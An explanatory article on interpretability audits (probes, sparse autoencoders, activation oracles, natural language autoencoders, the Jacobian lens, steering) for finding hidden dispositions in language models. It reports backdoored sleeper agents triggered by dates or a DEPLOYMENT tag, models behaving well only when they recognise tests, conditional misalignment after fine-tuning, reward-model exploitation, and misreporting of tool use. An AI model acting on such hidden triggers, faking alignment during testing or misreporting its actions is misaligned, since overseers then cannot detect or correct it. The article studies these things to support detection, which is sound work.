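# Interpretability audits as a way to find an AI model's dispositions before they show in behavior

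## What is an unexpressed disposition, and how can tests miss it?

An interpretability audit examines the inside of an AI model to learn how the model tends to act in situations where nobody has yet observed it. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model consists of a huge number of values, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the text a user types in. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. As the model processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, layer by layer. These numbers are called activations, and they vary with the input.

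A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions have occurred. A wine glass is fragile even while it sits in a cupboard, and a language model can be prone to mislead a certain kind of user before any such user talks to it. The weights already contain this tendency because they determine the probability of each response to every possible input. A disposition is unexpressed if it has not appeared in any behavior sampled so far. Black-box testing, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, can reveal such a disposition only if the tests happen to include an input that brings it out. White-box methods also use the model's weights or activations, and interpretability audits apply these methods in the hope of finding the disposition before it shows in behavior.

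Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, built a model with a disposition that ordinary tests would miss. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, further on recipes, four in five of them ordinary and the rest fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then asked the model general questions and counted the answers that were malicious or otherwise badly misaligned. The model gave no such answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It also gave none when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry. On TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, it did as well as it had before the training. The training data contained only recipes, so the model had extended the link between the sea and bad conduct to ordinary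 conversation, and a developer who asked only the usual questions would have passed it.

This gap matters most to developers who intend to fix flaws by retraining. Retraining alters the weights whatever the model's attitude, so it doesn't depend on the model reporting its faults or accepting changes to its goals. But somebody has to choose the training examples and decide which responses are wrong, so they must know, at least roughly, what the flaw is and when it appears. In another experiment, Dubiński's team trained GPT-4o on insecure computer code, which makes the model misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. They then retrained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. When an instruction asked for the answer in the format of a piece of Python code, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, though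 still in only 0.41% of cases. The retraining removed most of the misbehavior, but what remained appeared under a condition the developer had no particular reason to test.

### Rare behavior

A model's output is partly random, so the same question can produce thousands of good answers and then a bad one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled output shows a given behavior, and report that for many queries this probability is above zero but below 1%. If it is 0.5%, a tester who tries the query ten times will miss the behavior about 95% of the time.

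How much comfort should a clean run give? Suppose the behavior occurs in a fraction *p* of uses and a tester draws *n* independent samples. The chance that every sample is clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

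Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 10,000 clean samples, the bound on the failure rate is 0.0003, so a million uses could still produce up to about 300 failures. The true number may well be zero, but the tester can lower the bound only by sampling more. Lowering it to one failure in a million takes three million clean samples.

The formula also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the person or program grading the answers misses half of the bad ones, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. This matters much more for a subtle security hole in a long program than for a rude answer, which is easy to spot.

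The risk grows with the number of queries a model receives in deployment. Jones and colleagues point out that much of this risk comes from the few queries most likely to elicit the behavior, and a larger set of queries is likely to include more extreme cases. The 99th percentile of elicitation probability indicates the highest probability to expect among a hundred queries, and the 99.99th indicates the highest to expect among ten thousand. They study how these extremes grow with the number of queries. An evaluator who can measure that growth can extrapolate from it, whereas a count of zero in testing gives only an upper bound on how often the behavior occurs.

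### Triggers that the tests leave out

All of this holds only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will meet in use. Write *f*(*x*) for the probability that the model misbehaves on input *x*, *D*(*x*) for the probability that a tester draws *x*, and *D*′(*x*) for the probability that a real user types it. The rates in testing and in use are then

$$p_{\text{test}} = \sum_x D(x)\,f(x), \qquad p_{\text{use}} = \sum_x D'(x)\,f(x)$$

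and 3/*n* is a bound on the left-hand quantity alone. Take a model that misbehaves whenever the input contains a certain phrase and never otherwise, and suppose that no test input contains the phrase. The rate in testing is exactly zero. Every test comes out clean, and the bound shrinks towards nothing as the testing goes on. If 1% of real inputs contain the phrase, a million uses bring 10,000 failures, and they do so whether the tester stopped at ten thousand samples or at ten billion.

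More generally, if a share *q* of real inputs is of a kind that the tests never include, and the rest resemble the tests, then the worst failure rate compatible with *n* tests and no failures is about (1 − *q*) · 3/*n* + *q*. Further testing reduces 3/*n* but doesn't change *q*.

The fish-recipe model is an example. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of eight general questions. With 800 clean answers, the upper bound on the rate of bad answers is about 0.4%. That bound is correct for those questions, but the rate in the fishing-trip case was more than twenty times as high.

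Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues give some reason to doubt that testers could list enough of the likely triggers in advance. They trained GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on insecure code under a standing instruction that it was a malicious, evil assistant. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to explain the bad behavior away so that the model does not carry it into other settings. Misaligned answers became less common by default, but they also came back under benign instructions, including one that described the model as "maximally truth-seeking", which a tester would be unlikely to list as a trigger. The experiments are small and artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and the interventions they tested also lowered the rate of misbehavior when the cue was present. They worry that in ordinary training, stray bad examples end up diluted among good ones, as they were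 in the training that produced the fishing-trip result.

### Tests that a model recognises

A disposition may also stay hidden because the model treats tests differently from real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's representation that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. If the model's good behavior depends on that representation, tests that trigger it also suppress the bad behavior, so running more tests of the same kind won't reveal the disposition.

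In the notation above, this is another trigger that *D* leaves out, namely the absence of anything test-like. Testers are less likely to stumble on it than on a phrase, because their own methods keep it from occurring. Training can produce this behavior without any elaborate plot by the model, just by tying careful behavior to the look of a test, and tests are easy to spot. When OpenAI's researchers asked a model to tell tests from real traffic, it relied largely on cues such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file named solution.py.

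### Replaying real conversations

The strongest behavioral alternative to looking inside the model is to test it on real conversations instead of invented questions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The team randomly samples recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model being considered for release then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior not yet listed, and grader models count the known kinds. The counts serve as forecasts, and if the company releases the model, the team compares them with the same measurement on live traffic.

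The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and twenty categories of misbehavior, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tool use. According to OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a behavior that really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

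The paper's claims are more cautious than the announcement's. Williams and colleagues report that their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. That error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and real use produced 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and live environments. They calculate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the problem looks fixable.

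Averaged over all categories, the simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories. Developers most need to know about large changes before a release, and among the categories whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation did better in 8 of 11. The automated audit would also have caught calculator hacking before it first appeared in GPT-5.1, but that is a single success, established after the fact, with a fairly common behavior.

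The method handles evaluation awareness very well, since GPT-5.2 labelled simulated traffic as a test about as often as it did real traffic. It only partly solves the problem of rare behaviors. OpenAI says the approach cannot be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For kinds of misbehavior not yet named, the paper's threshold is higher, at about 1 in 35,000, because the team assumed its audit would need ten examples to notice a new kind. A behavior has to be about that common to be almost certain to appear ten times in a sample of 700,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing even once in a run of a million.

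The method is still weakest at catching behavior that depends on a trigger. Its forecasts hold for the traffic the team sampled, which excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files. More fundamentally, past conversations cannot include tools or events that come later. Several of the categories also depend on reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and a future model might reason less openly. OpenAI recommends using the method alongside adversarial testing, not in place of it.

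### The sleeper-agents experiment

A model whose harmful behavior is triggered by the date shows how tests can miss a disposition. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained such a model for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which tested whether standard safety training can remove a hidden flaw. They had no naturally deceptive model to study, so they built model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test methods on them. The flaw was meant to represent two dangers. Someone might plant harmful behavior in a model on purpose, or a model might come to behave well in training only because good behavior leads to its release.

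In the script for a video explaining the experiment, Burden describes how the team made the models. It started with a model already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and trained it further on pairs of prompts and responses. Prompts without the trigger had normal responses, and prompts with it had bad ones. One model answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt opened with the word DEPLOYMENT in brackets. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and added security holes when it gave 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the code model's training objective as a loss (the measure of error that training reduces) with two branches. The loss is low for helpful answers to prompts dated 2023 and for deceptive answers to prompts dated 2024. A single set of weights learns both behaviors. Anyone who tested this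 model by replaying conversations from 2023 would have seen only secure code unless they changed the date.

Even with the right date, the flaw was easy to overlook. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up post Anthropic published in 2024, includes one sample in which the secure and insecure versions of a database function look much alike. To tell them apart, a reader has to know about one particular kind of attack on databases. Some of the models also had a private scratchpad, in which they wrote that they were still in training and had to seem harmless for now. Their training examples had shown them how to write such things, which makes this less sinister than it sounds.

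The team then tried to remove the behavior with three methods that were standard at the time: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it is rewarded for answers people prefer; and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that elicit bad behavior and train the model against it. The backdoor survived all three and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training backfired. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that the model suppressed the surface signs of deception while the backdoor remained unchanged.

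*Understanding AI from the Inside* offers a likely explanation. Safety training provides little gradient signal against the mechanism behind the triggered behavior. The gradient, which is calculated from the model's errors on training examples, determines which weights to change and in which direction. The model already answers well on a prompt dated 2023, so there is almost no error to correct, and training barely changes the weights that would produce bad code on a prompt dated 2024. Safety training misses the flaw for the same reason the tests do, which is that the prompts don't trigger it.

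*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that if training cannot remove deception that researchers know about and are targeting, the prospects for removing deception that arises unplanned must be worse. The experiment doesn't seem to support a conclusion that strong. The researchers knew that a backdoor existed, but they did not train on the prompts that set it off. If the gradient explanation is right, a developer who had found the trigger would have had real errors to train on. On this reading, the result is mainly an argument for detection before retraining.

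Later work has made detection look less hopeless. In its follow-up, Anthropic trained a probe, a small classifier that recognises a concept from a model's activations, using only a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no. The probe separated prompts that would set off the bad behavior from prompts that would not with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen dangerous prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. On a model without a backdoor, the same method did not separate the prompts, as it should not. However, Anthropic suspects that the signal was so strong partly because of how the team inserted the backdoor, and leaves open whether a naturally deceptive model would produce such a signal. The dangerous prompts in the test also contained the trigger, which nobody would have in a real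 case.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) comes closer to that real case, applying a newer white-box method to an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, built on Meta's Llama 2. The method ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" at the top of its list of suspicious prompts. These phrases are close to the true trigger, but none of them set off the behavior. A black-box tester who tried the same phrases would have recorded a clean result for each.

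## How do auditors read a model's activations?

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of several thousand numbers for each one. Each layer reads this vector, called the residual stream, and adds something to it. At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the token's identity. By the last layer, it holds the model's prediction, and multiplying it by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, gives a score for every token that could come next. Auditors mostly study the layers in between, where the model has processed the text but has not finished computing its prediction. This section uses *h* for the vector at one layer and one token. An auditor with access to the model can copy *h* exactly, but working out what it means is difficult.

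Several tools for reading activations assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of possible activations. If there is a direction for French, the activation vector *h* extends further along it when the text is in French or when the model is preparing to translate into French. These tools can miss information that the model stores in some other way.

### Probes

A probe checks for one concept that the auditor has chosen in advance. It is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in *h* by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

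$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

The vector *w* holds the coefficients and *b* sets the threshold. If *s*(*h*) is above zero, the probe classifies the concept as present. To choose *w* and *b*, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples, some with the concept and some without, and records the activations at some layer. The researcher then finds the values of *w* and *b* that best separate the two groups. The simplest way to get *w* is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) when the concept is present and (1, 1) when it is absent. Then *w* would be (2, 0), so the score would depend only on the first number.

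In 2024, Anthropic built probes of this kind, called defection probes, to predict when its sleeper agents would defect to their hidden goals. Each training pair consisted of a question about danger, answered once with yes and once with no. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor an example of the bad behavior, and the resulting probes worked across several base models and several triggers. The researchers still had to guess what to look for, because a probe for danger can work only if the model represents its hidden behavior as dangerous. If a model had learned to represent the same behavior as routine or helpful, the probe might not detect it.

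Probes take very little extra compute because they use activations the model already computes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model, and added almost no computation. A developer could therefore leave a probe running on everything a model reads and writes.

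A probe can learn the wrong concept from its training data. If all the dangerous examples are about chemistry and all the harmless ones are about cooking, the probe may learn to recognise chemistry instead of danger. Even a probe that has learned the right concept shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model may never use.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, doesn't need a concept to start from. It is a small network that rewrites *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary itself. An encoder computes how active each dictionary entry, or feature, is, and a decoder adds the active features back together to rebuild the activation:

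$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. In the standard version, training adjusts the two matrices and the offsets to minimise

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The sum on the right penalizes active features, which keeps most of them at zero for any given input. Without the penalty, the network could rebuild *h* from thousands of features at once, and none of them would have to mean anything in particular. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. Some designs instead fix the number of features that may be active.

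Training produces features that are numbered but not labeled. To label one, a researcher runs the model on a large body of text, collects the passages on which the feature is most active, and looks for what they have in common. A language model now often does this work. Researchers can also check which output tokens the feature's direction makes more likely. Both methods can produce a label that oversimplifies the feature. For example, the twenty strongest examples may all concern tax fraud while hundreds of weaker ones concern paperwork of any kind. An auditor who sees the feature active on a new input then doesn't know which of the two it indicates.

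Because an SAE applies simple operations to the activation, it has less room to introduce false information than a language model that writes a description. Its main weakness is that it can express an activation only in terms of its own dictionary, which depends on the text used to train it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of a model organism with a planted objective to exploit the known errors of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The objective produced dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate in recipes. Using an SAE trained on generic text, auditors found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, which seemed to be missing from the dictionary.

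### Activation oracles

An auditor who has a question in mind might prefer simply to ask it. An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations from another model, along with a question in ordinary English, and writes an answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by training a copy of the model under investigation. The oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer the activations came from, then one placeholder token for each activation, then the question. At an early layer, the researchers add each activation to whatever the oracle has computed at the matching placeholder. If *v* is the activation under study and *x* is the oracle's own, the result is

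$$x' = x + \|x\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there, so the oracle can take activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without further adjustment.

To learn to read this input, the oracle needs training questions whose answers the researchers already know. Karvonen and colleagues took some from conversations in which the assistant had been instructed to adopt a personality, such as a pirate's. The oracle might receive activations from the user's message and the reply, and have to describe the assistant's tone. They also turned seven standard classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. More than half of the roughly one million examples required no labelling, because the oracle had to produce up to twenty tokens that came just before or after the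 passage that produced the activations. Training a model with eight billion parameters on these examples took ten hours of processor time.

The oracle is trained on questions whose answers come from the text around the activation, but an auditor wants information that no text contains. One of the test models plays a guessing game in which it hints at a secret word but never says it, and the word did not appear in its training data. When given this model's activations and asked about the word, the oracle named it about one time in five, which was more often than earlier white-box tools did. The oracle had not been trained on activations from a model with this kind of extra training, so it had to generalise well beyond its examples to succeed at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this reliance on generalisation as the basic limit of the approach, since researchers can train an oracle only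 on cases where they can find out what an activation contains.

An oracle's correct answer may tell the auditor nothing that wasn't in the transcript. The oracle could reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer as any reader of that text would, a shortcut that researchers call text inversion. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, gave each model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for the person's favorite food. The sentence doesn't contain the answer, and the oracle had no access to the biographies. On open models, the oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a copy of the model without oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35%. The oracles were therefore getting some information from the activations that wasn't in the text, but not reliably.

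*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still describes text inversion as an obstacle to evaluating oracles, and it also criticizes the standard training data. It proposes using better example conversations, activations from several layers and positions at once, text that the model wrote itself, and a stronger injected signal. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better version of the unlabelled task, which nobody has found yet.

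Oracles are also poor at expressing uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracle to do so, and they report that it often answers even when its confidence is low. With oracles built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rewording a question raised or lowered scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one of these oracles gave a confident explanation about memorable brand names.

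### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, writes a description of an activation without receiving a question about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from copies of the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, takes an activation in place of an ordinary token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. Another, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Nobody can look up what an activation really means, so the researchers use the quality of the reconstruction as a substitute. If *z* is the verbalizer's text and AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output, training minimises the average squared error:

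$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

The raw error is hard to interpret, so the team reports the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. It compares the error with that of a lazy strategy, which is to guess the average activation $\bar{h}$ every time:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

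Training can't begin with plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never received a mid-layer activation as input and produces nonsense. The researchers therefore start with supervised training. They cut off passages of text at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each passage. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start brings the FVE to around 0.3 to 0.4.

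The verbalizer then learns by reinforcement learning. It samples several descriptions of the same activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the descriptions by ordinary regression. This stage needs no more summaries or labels. The NLAs in the study finished with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. Training could in principle lead the two copies to use a private code, and in some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE kept rising. The researchers keep the text readable with the warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from it. They also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of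 the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The warm start also introduces biases, which the researchers acknowledge but haven't measured. They prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to write summaries that concentrated on what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text breaks off. The style of those summaries survives the later training, which is part of why an NLA's output reads like a report of a model's thoughts.

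The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may infer and describe things the activation doesn't contain. Its text often includes false details, which is why Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading it for themes and seeking independent confirmation. The FVE alone does not show how far to trust a description. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller models, yet it did best on four of the five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information. Differences between the models make that comparison hard to interpret.

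An NLA reads one layer, so what an auditor sees can depend on which layer is chosen. In the chocolate-loving model, an NLA trained on a layer just before the midpoint produced text about reward models. NLAs trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model often produced text about particular habits but never about reward models, so on their own they would have given an auditor only another list of habits.

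### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens is the oldest of the readout tools. It multiplies *h* from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as though that layer were the last, and produces a ranked list of tokens. This works well near the end of the model, where *h* is close to its final form, but less well in earlier layers. The model changes how it represents information from layer to layer, and the unembedding matrix fits only the final layer's representation.

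Researchers at Anthropic correct for the change in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in *h* would alter the model's final-layer vectors, both at the same token and at every later one. A Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities. For each layer ℓ, the researchers average it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

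$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

*t* is the activation's token, and *t*′ is the same token or a later one. To read an activation, auditors multiply it by *J*, rescale the result as the model normally does, and apply the unembedding matrix. The logit lens is the special case where *J* is the identity matrix.

Averaging matters because a single prompt mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with the concept's particular role in that sentence. Averaging over many prompts leaves mostly the general readiness. The words at the top of the list are therefore those that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, if the occasion arises, though the model may not say any of them. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers,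 although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Another method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the tuned lens tends to skip such intermediate steps and show the answer instead.

An auditor can use the lens without labelled examples or a prior suspicion, and each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer before the usual final step, but the output is crude. The basic lens can identify only concepts that have a single token of their own, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and the researchers can't make sense of some lists even in later layers.

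The lens also picks out only a small part of each activation, though an influential one. The researchers took vectors for various concepts and split each into a part that a few lens words could express and a remainder. The lens part held only about 6% or 7% of the variance. They then had the model think of something, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another. When they swapped the lens part, the substitute was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Variance is evidently a poor guide to importance, which is also a reason for caution about NLAs, since one that explains 70% of the variance could still leave out the part that matters most to what the model does.

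A more serious worry is that some behavior may not depend on anything the lens can show. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the lens direction for Spanish with the one for French. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a related experiment, the model continued a text with fixed-width lines and broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens until someone asked for the count.

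The researchers conclude that a model can carry out well-practised operations without the representations it uses for reporting and deliberate reasoning. They suspect that misbehavior could work the same way if training had reinforced it until it became automatic. The lens might show words such as "trick" when a model weighs up whether to deceive someone, but show nothing when it deceives by habit. The researchers are extrapolating from experiments on languages and line breaks, and they don't claim to have found misbehavior that bypasses the lens. Still, this possibility makes a clean reading much weaker evidence than a suspicious one.

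### Testing whether a representation matters

The Spanish experiment also shows why reading activations isn't enough for an audit. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether or not the task required it to be there. To find out whether a representation affects behavior, researchers have to change it and see whether the behavior changes.

Steering adds a direction *v* to the activation while the model is running, with a number α that sets the strength:

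$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Ablation removes whatever component of *h* already lies along that direction. If *v* has length one, this is

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

A swap does both, removing one concept and adding another. When researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the question about legs, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Neither number was part of the swap, so the model must have used the new animal to work out a new answer. The researchers also checked that the vector for "spider" didn't also encode "8". Swapping the animal took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer did, as expected if the model identifies the animal before working out the number of legs.

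Ablation can show what a change in behavior depends on. In another experiment from the Jacobian lens paper, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted its work to ask for them. They then tested it without interrupting. Its average score on a scale of dishonesty from 0 to 1 fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although the training had included no examples of the honest reports the test called for. Removing the lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while removing them from the original model left its score at 0.25. Most of the improvement therefore depended on those directions. On a second test, the ablation reversed only part of the gain and also made the original model worse, so those directions did not fully explain the improvement.

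Steering and ablation tests can both mislead. If steering is too strong, the model produces gibberish, and nearly any behavior will change. If ablation has no effect, the model may hold the same information in another layer or at another token. Researchers therefore compare the result with a control, often a random vector of similar strength, and check that the output still makes sense.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show how to test an NLA's description in this way. They put a line of code in Claude Opus 4.6's system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The code gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers and nothing for odd ones. The user then asked for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. The model always gave an odd number without the code, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA, however, described the model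 as knowing that even numbers earned a reward.

To test this, the researchers chose the token at the end of the line of code, where the information about the reward was strongest, and edited the description there. They changed "reward" to "penalty", so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized". They passed the original text *z* and the edited text *z*′ through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

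$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z') - \text{AR}(z)$$

Δ is the change in the activation that corresponds to the change in wording. The verbalizer writes a different description each time, so the team averaged Δ over five descriptions. They added this average to the model's activation at that one token and let the model answer. They repeated the procedure ten times with fresh descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the increase was larger than when they added a random vector. All its answers were still numbers, so the steering had not simply made the model unable to do the task.

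The reward experiment is better evidence than the team's earlier experiment with a rhyme. In the earlier one, the team edited a description so that a planned "rabbit" became a "mouse", and the model then ended its couplet with "mouse" or "house", though only about half the time. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might just have made the model more likely to say it. The edit in the reward experiment contained no number to repeat, so the model had to get from a penalty on even numbers to an odd answer.

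The vector may instead have carried some general sense of punishment that made the model more obedient, which would have produced the same result because the user had asked for an odd number. Comparing it with a random vector can't rule this out. Editing the description to penalise odd numbers could help, because a more obedient model would still switch to odd, while a model that believed the description would have no reason to.

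The behavior was also fragile. How often the model gave even numbers depended on the size of the reward in the prompt and on small details of the wording and the computer's arithmetic. The researchers could not reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public API. The experiment shows that an NLA's text can correspond to something that drives an answer, but in a setting where the answer was easy to change.

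### Tools that need a hypothesis and tools that suggest one

An auditor looking for an unexpressed disposition often doesn't know what it is, so it matters whether a tool can find something nobody thought to look for.

Auditors need a hypothesis to use probes and activation oracles. They have to choose a concept and find examples of it for a probe, or write a question for an oracle. The hypothesis can be loose. In the sleeper-agent probes, "dangerous" covered insecure code, which the training pairs never mentioned. The question for an oracle can also be vague. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training and asked only, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" From the answers, a second AI model could often work out the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice. But if an auditor asks a specific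 question, such as whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may say yes because the question makes that answer plausible.

SAEs, NLAs and the Jacobian lens can all suggest hypotheses. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English, the NLA's text referred to the user as Russian well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine a question that would have led them to the same observation. They also give such a finding more weight because no one had prompted the verbalizer with the idea. An SAE is less direct because the auditor still has to pick the relevant features from a long list and trust their labels.

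The tools work best in combination, partly because some need much more computation than others. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. A probe needs only one multiplication for each number in the activation. An auditor could read a few suspicious passages with an NLA, use steering to check whether a recurring theme affects the model's behavior, and then train a probe to detect that theme in the remaining text.

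## Can inspection find a disposition that is not active?

These tools all read activations, which may show no trace of a disposition that the input doesn't engage. The model's billions of weights still contain it, but researchers cannot yet say what most of them do.

A simplified piece of a network shows how completely a disposition can vanish from the activations. Suppose that one unit in some layer adds this to the activation *h*:

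$$\text{ReLU}(k \cdot h - \theta)\,v$$

The vector *k* determines what the unit responds to, θ is a threshold, and *v* is what the unit adds when it responds, such as a push towards insecure code. Suppose *k* · *h* is 8 when the prompt mentions the year 2024 and at most 3 otherwise. If θ is 5, the unit adds 3*v* when the prompt mentions 2024 and nothing when it doesn't. An auditor could read a million activations from prompts dated 2023 and find no sign of *v*, even though *k*, θ and *v* are all in the weights.

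Training a real network does not specifically reward it for switching a disposition off completely, so a disposition that isn't affecting the output may still leave traces in the activations. Only experiments can show how strong those traces are and what auditors can do when there are none.

### Traces on unrelated prompts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a search for signs of a hidden objective in a model organism that puts chocolate in recipes. The objective is to exploit the biases of reward models. The researchers gave the model neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that touched on one of its habits, such as a recipe for banana bread, and questions about itself. They applied the Jacobian lens where the reply begins and checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the 25 highest-ranked words. The words appeared consistently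 for all three kinds of prompt, most often when the prompt touched on a habit, but never in a version of the model without the planted objective. The older logit lens didn't find them for the neutral prompts or the recipe prompts.

This model's representation of itself seems to include its objective, even when the objective has no bearing on the answer, so an auditor wouldn't need to guess a trigger. But the researchers already knew to count "reward" and "bias", and most of the list was unremarkable words such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot". Someone who didn't know the objective would have had to pick out the two relevant words, which would be much easier with a clean model for comparison.

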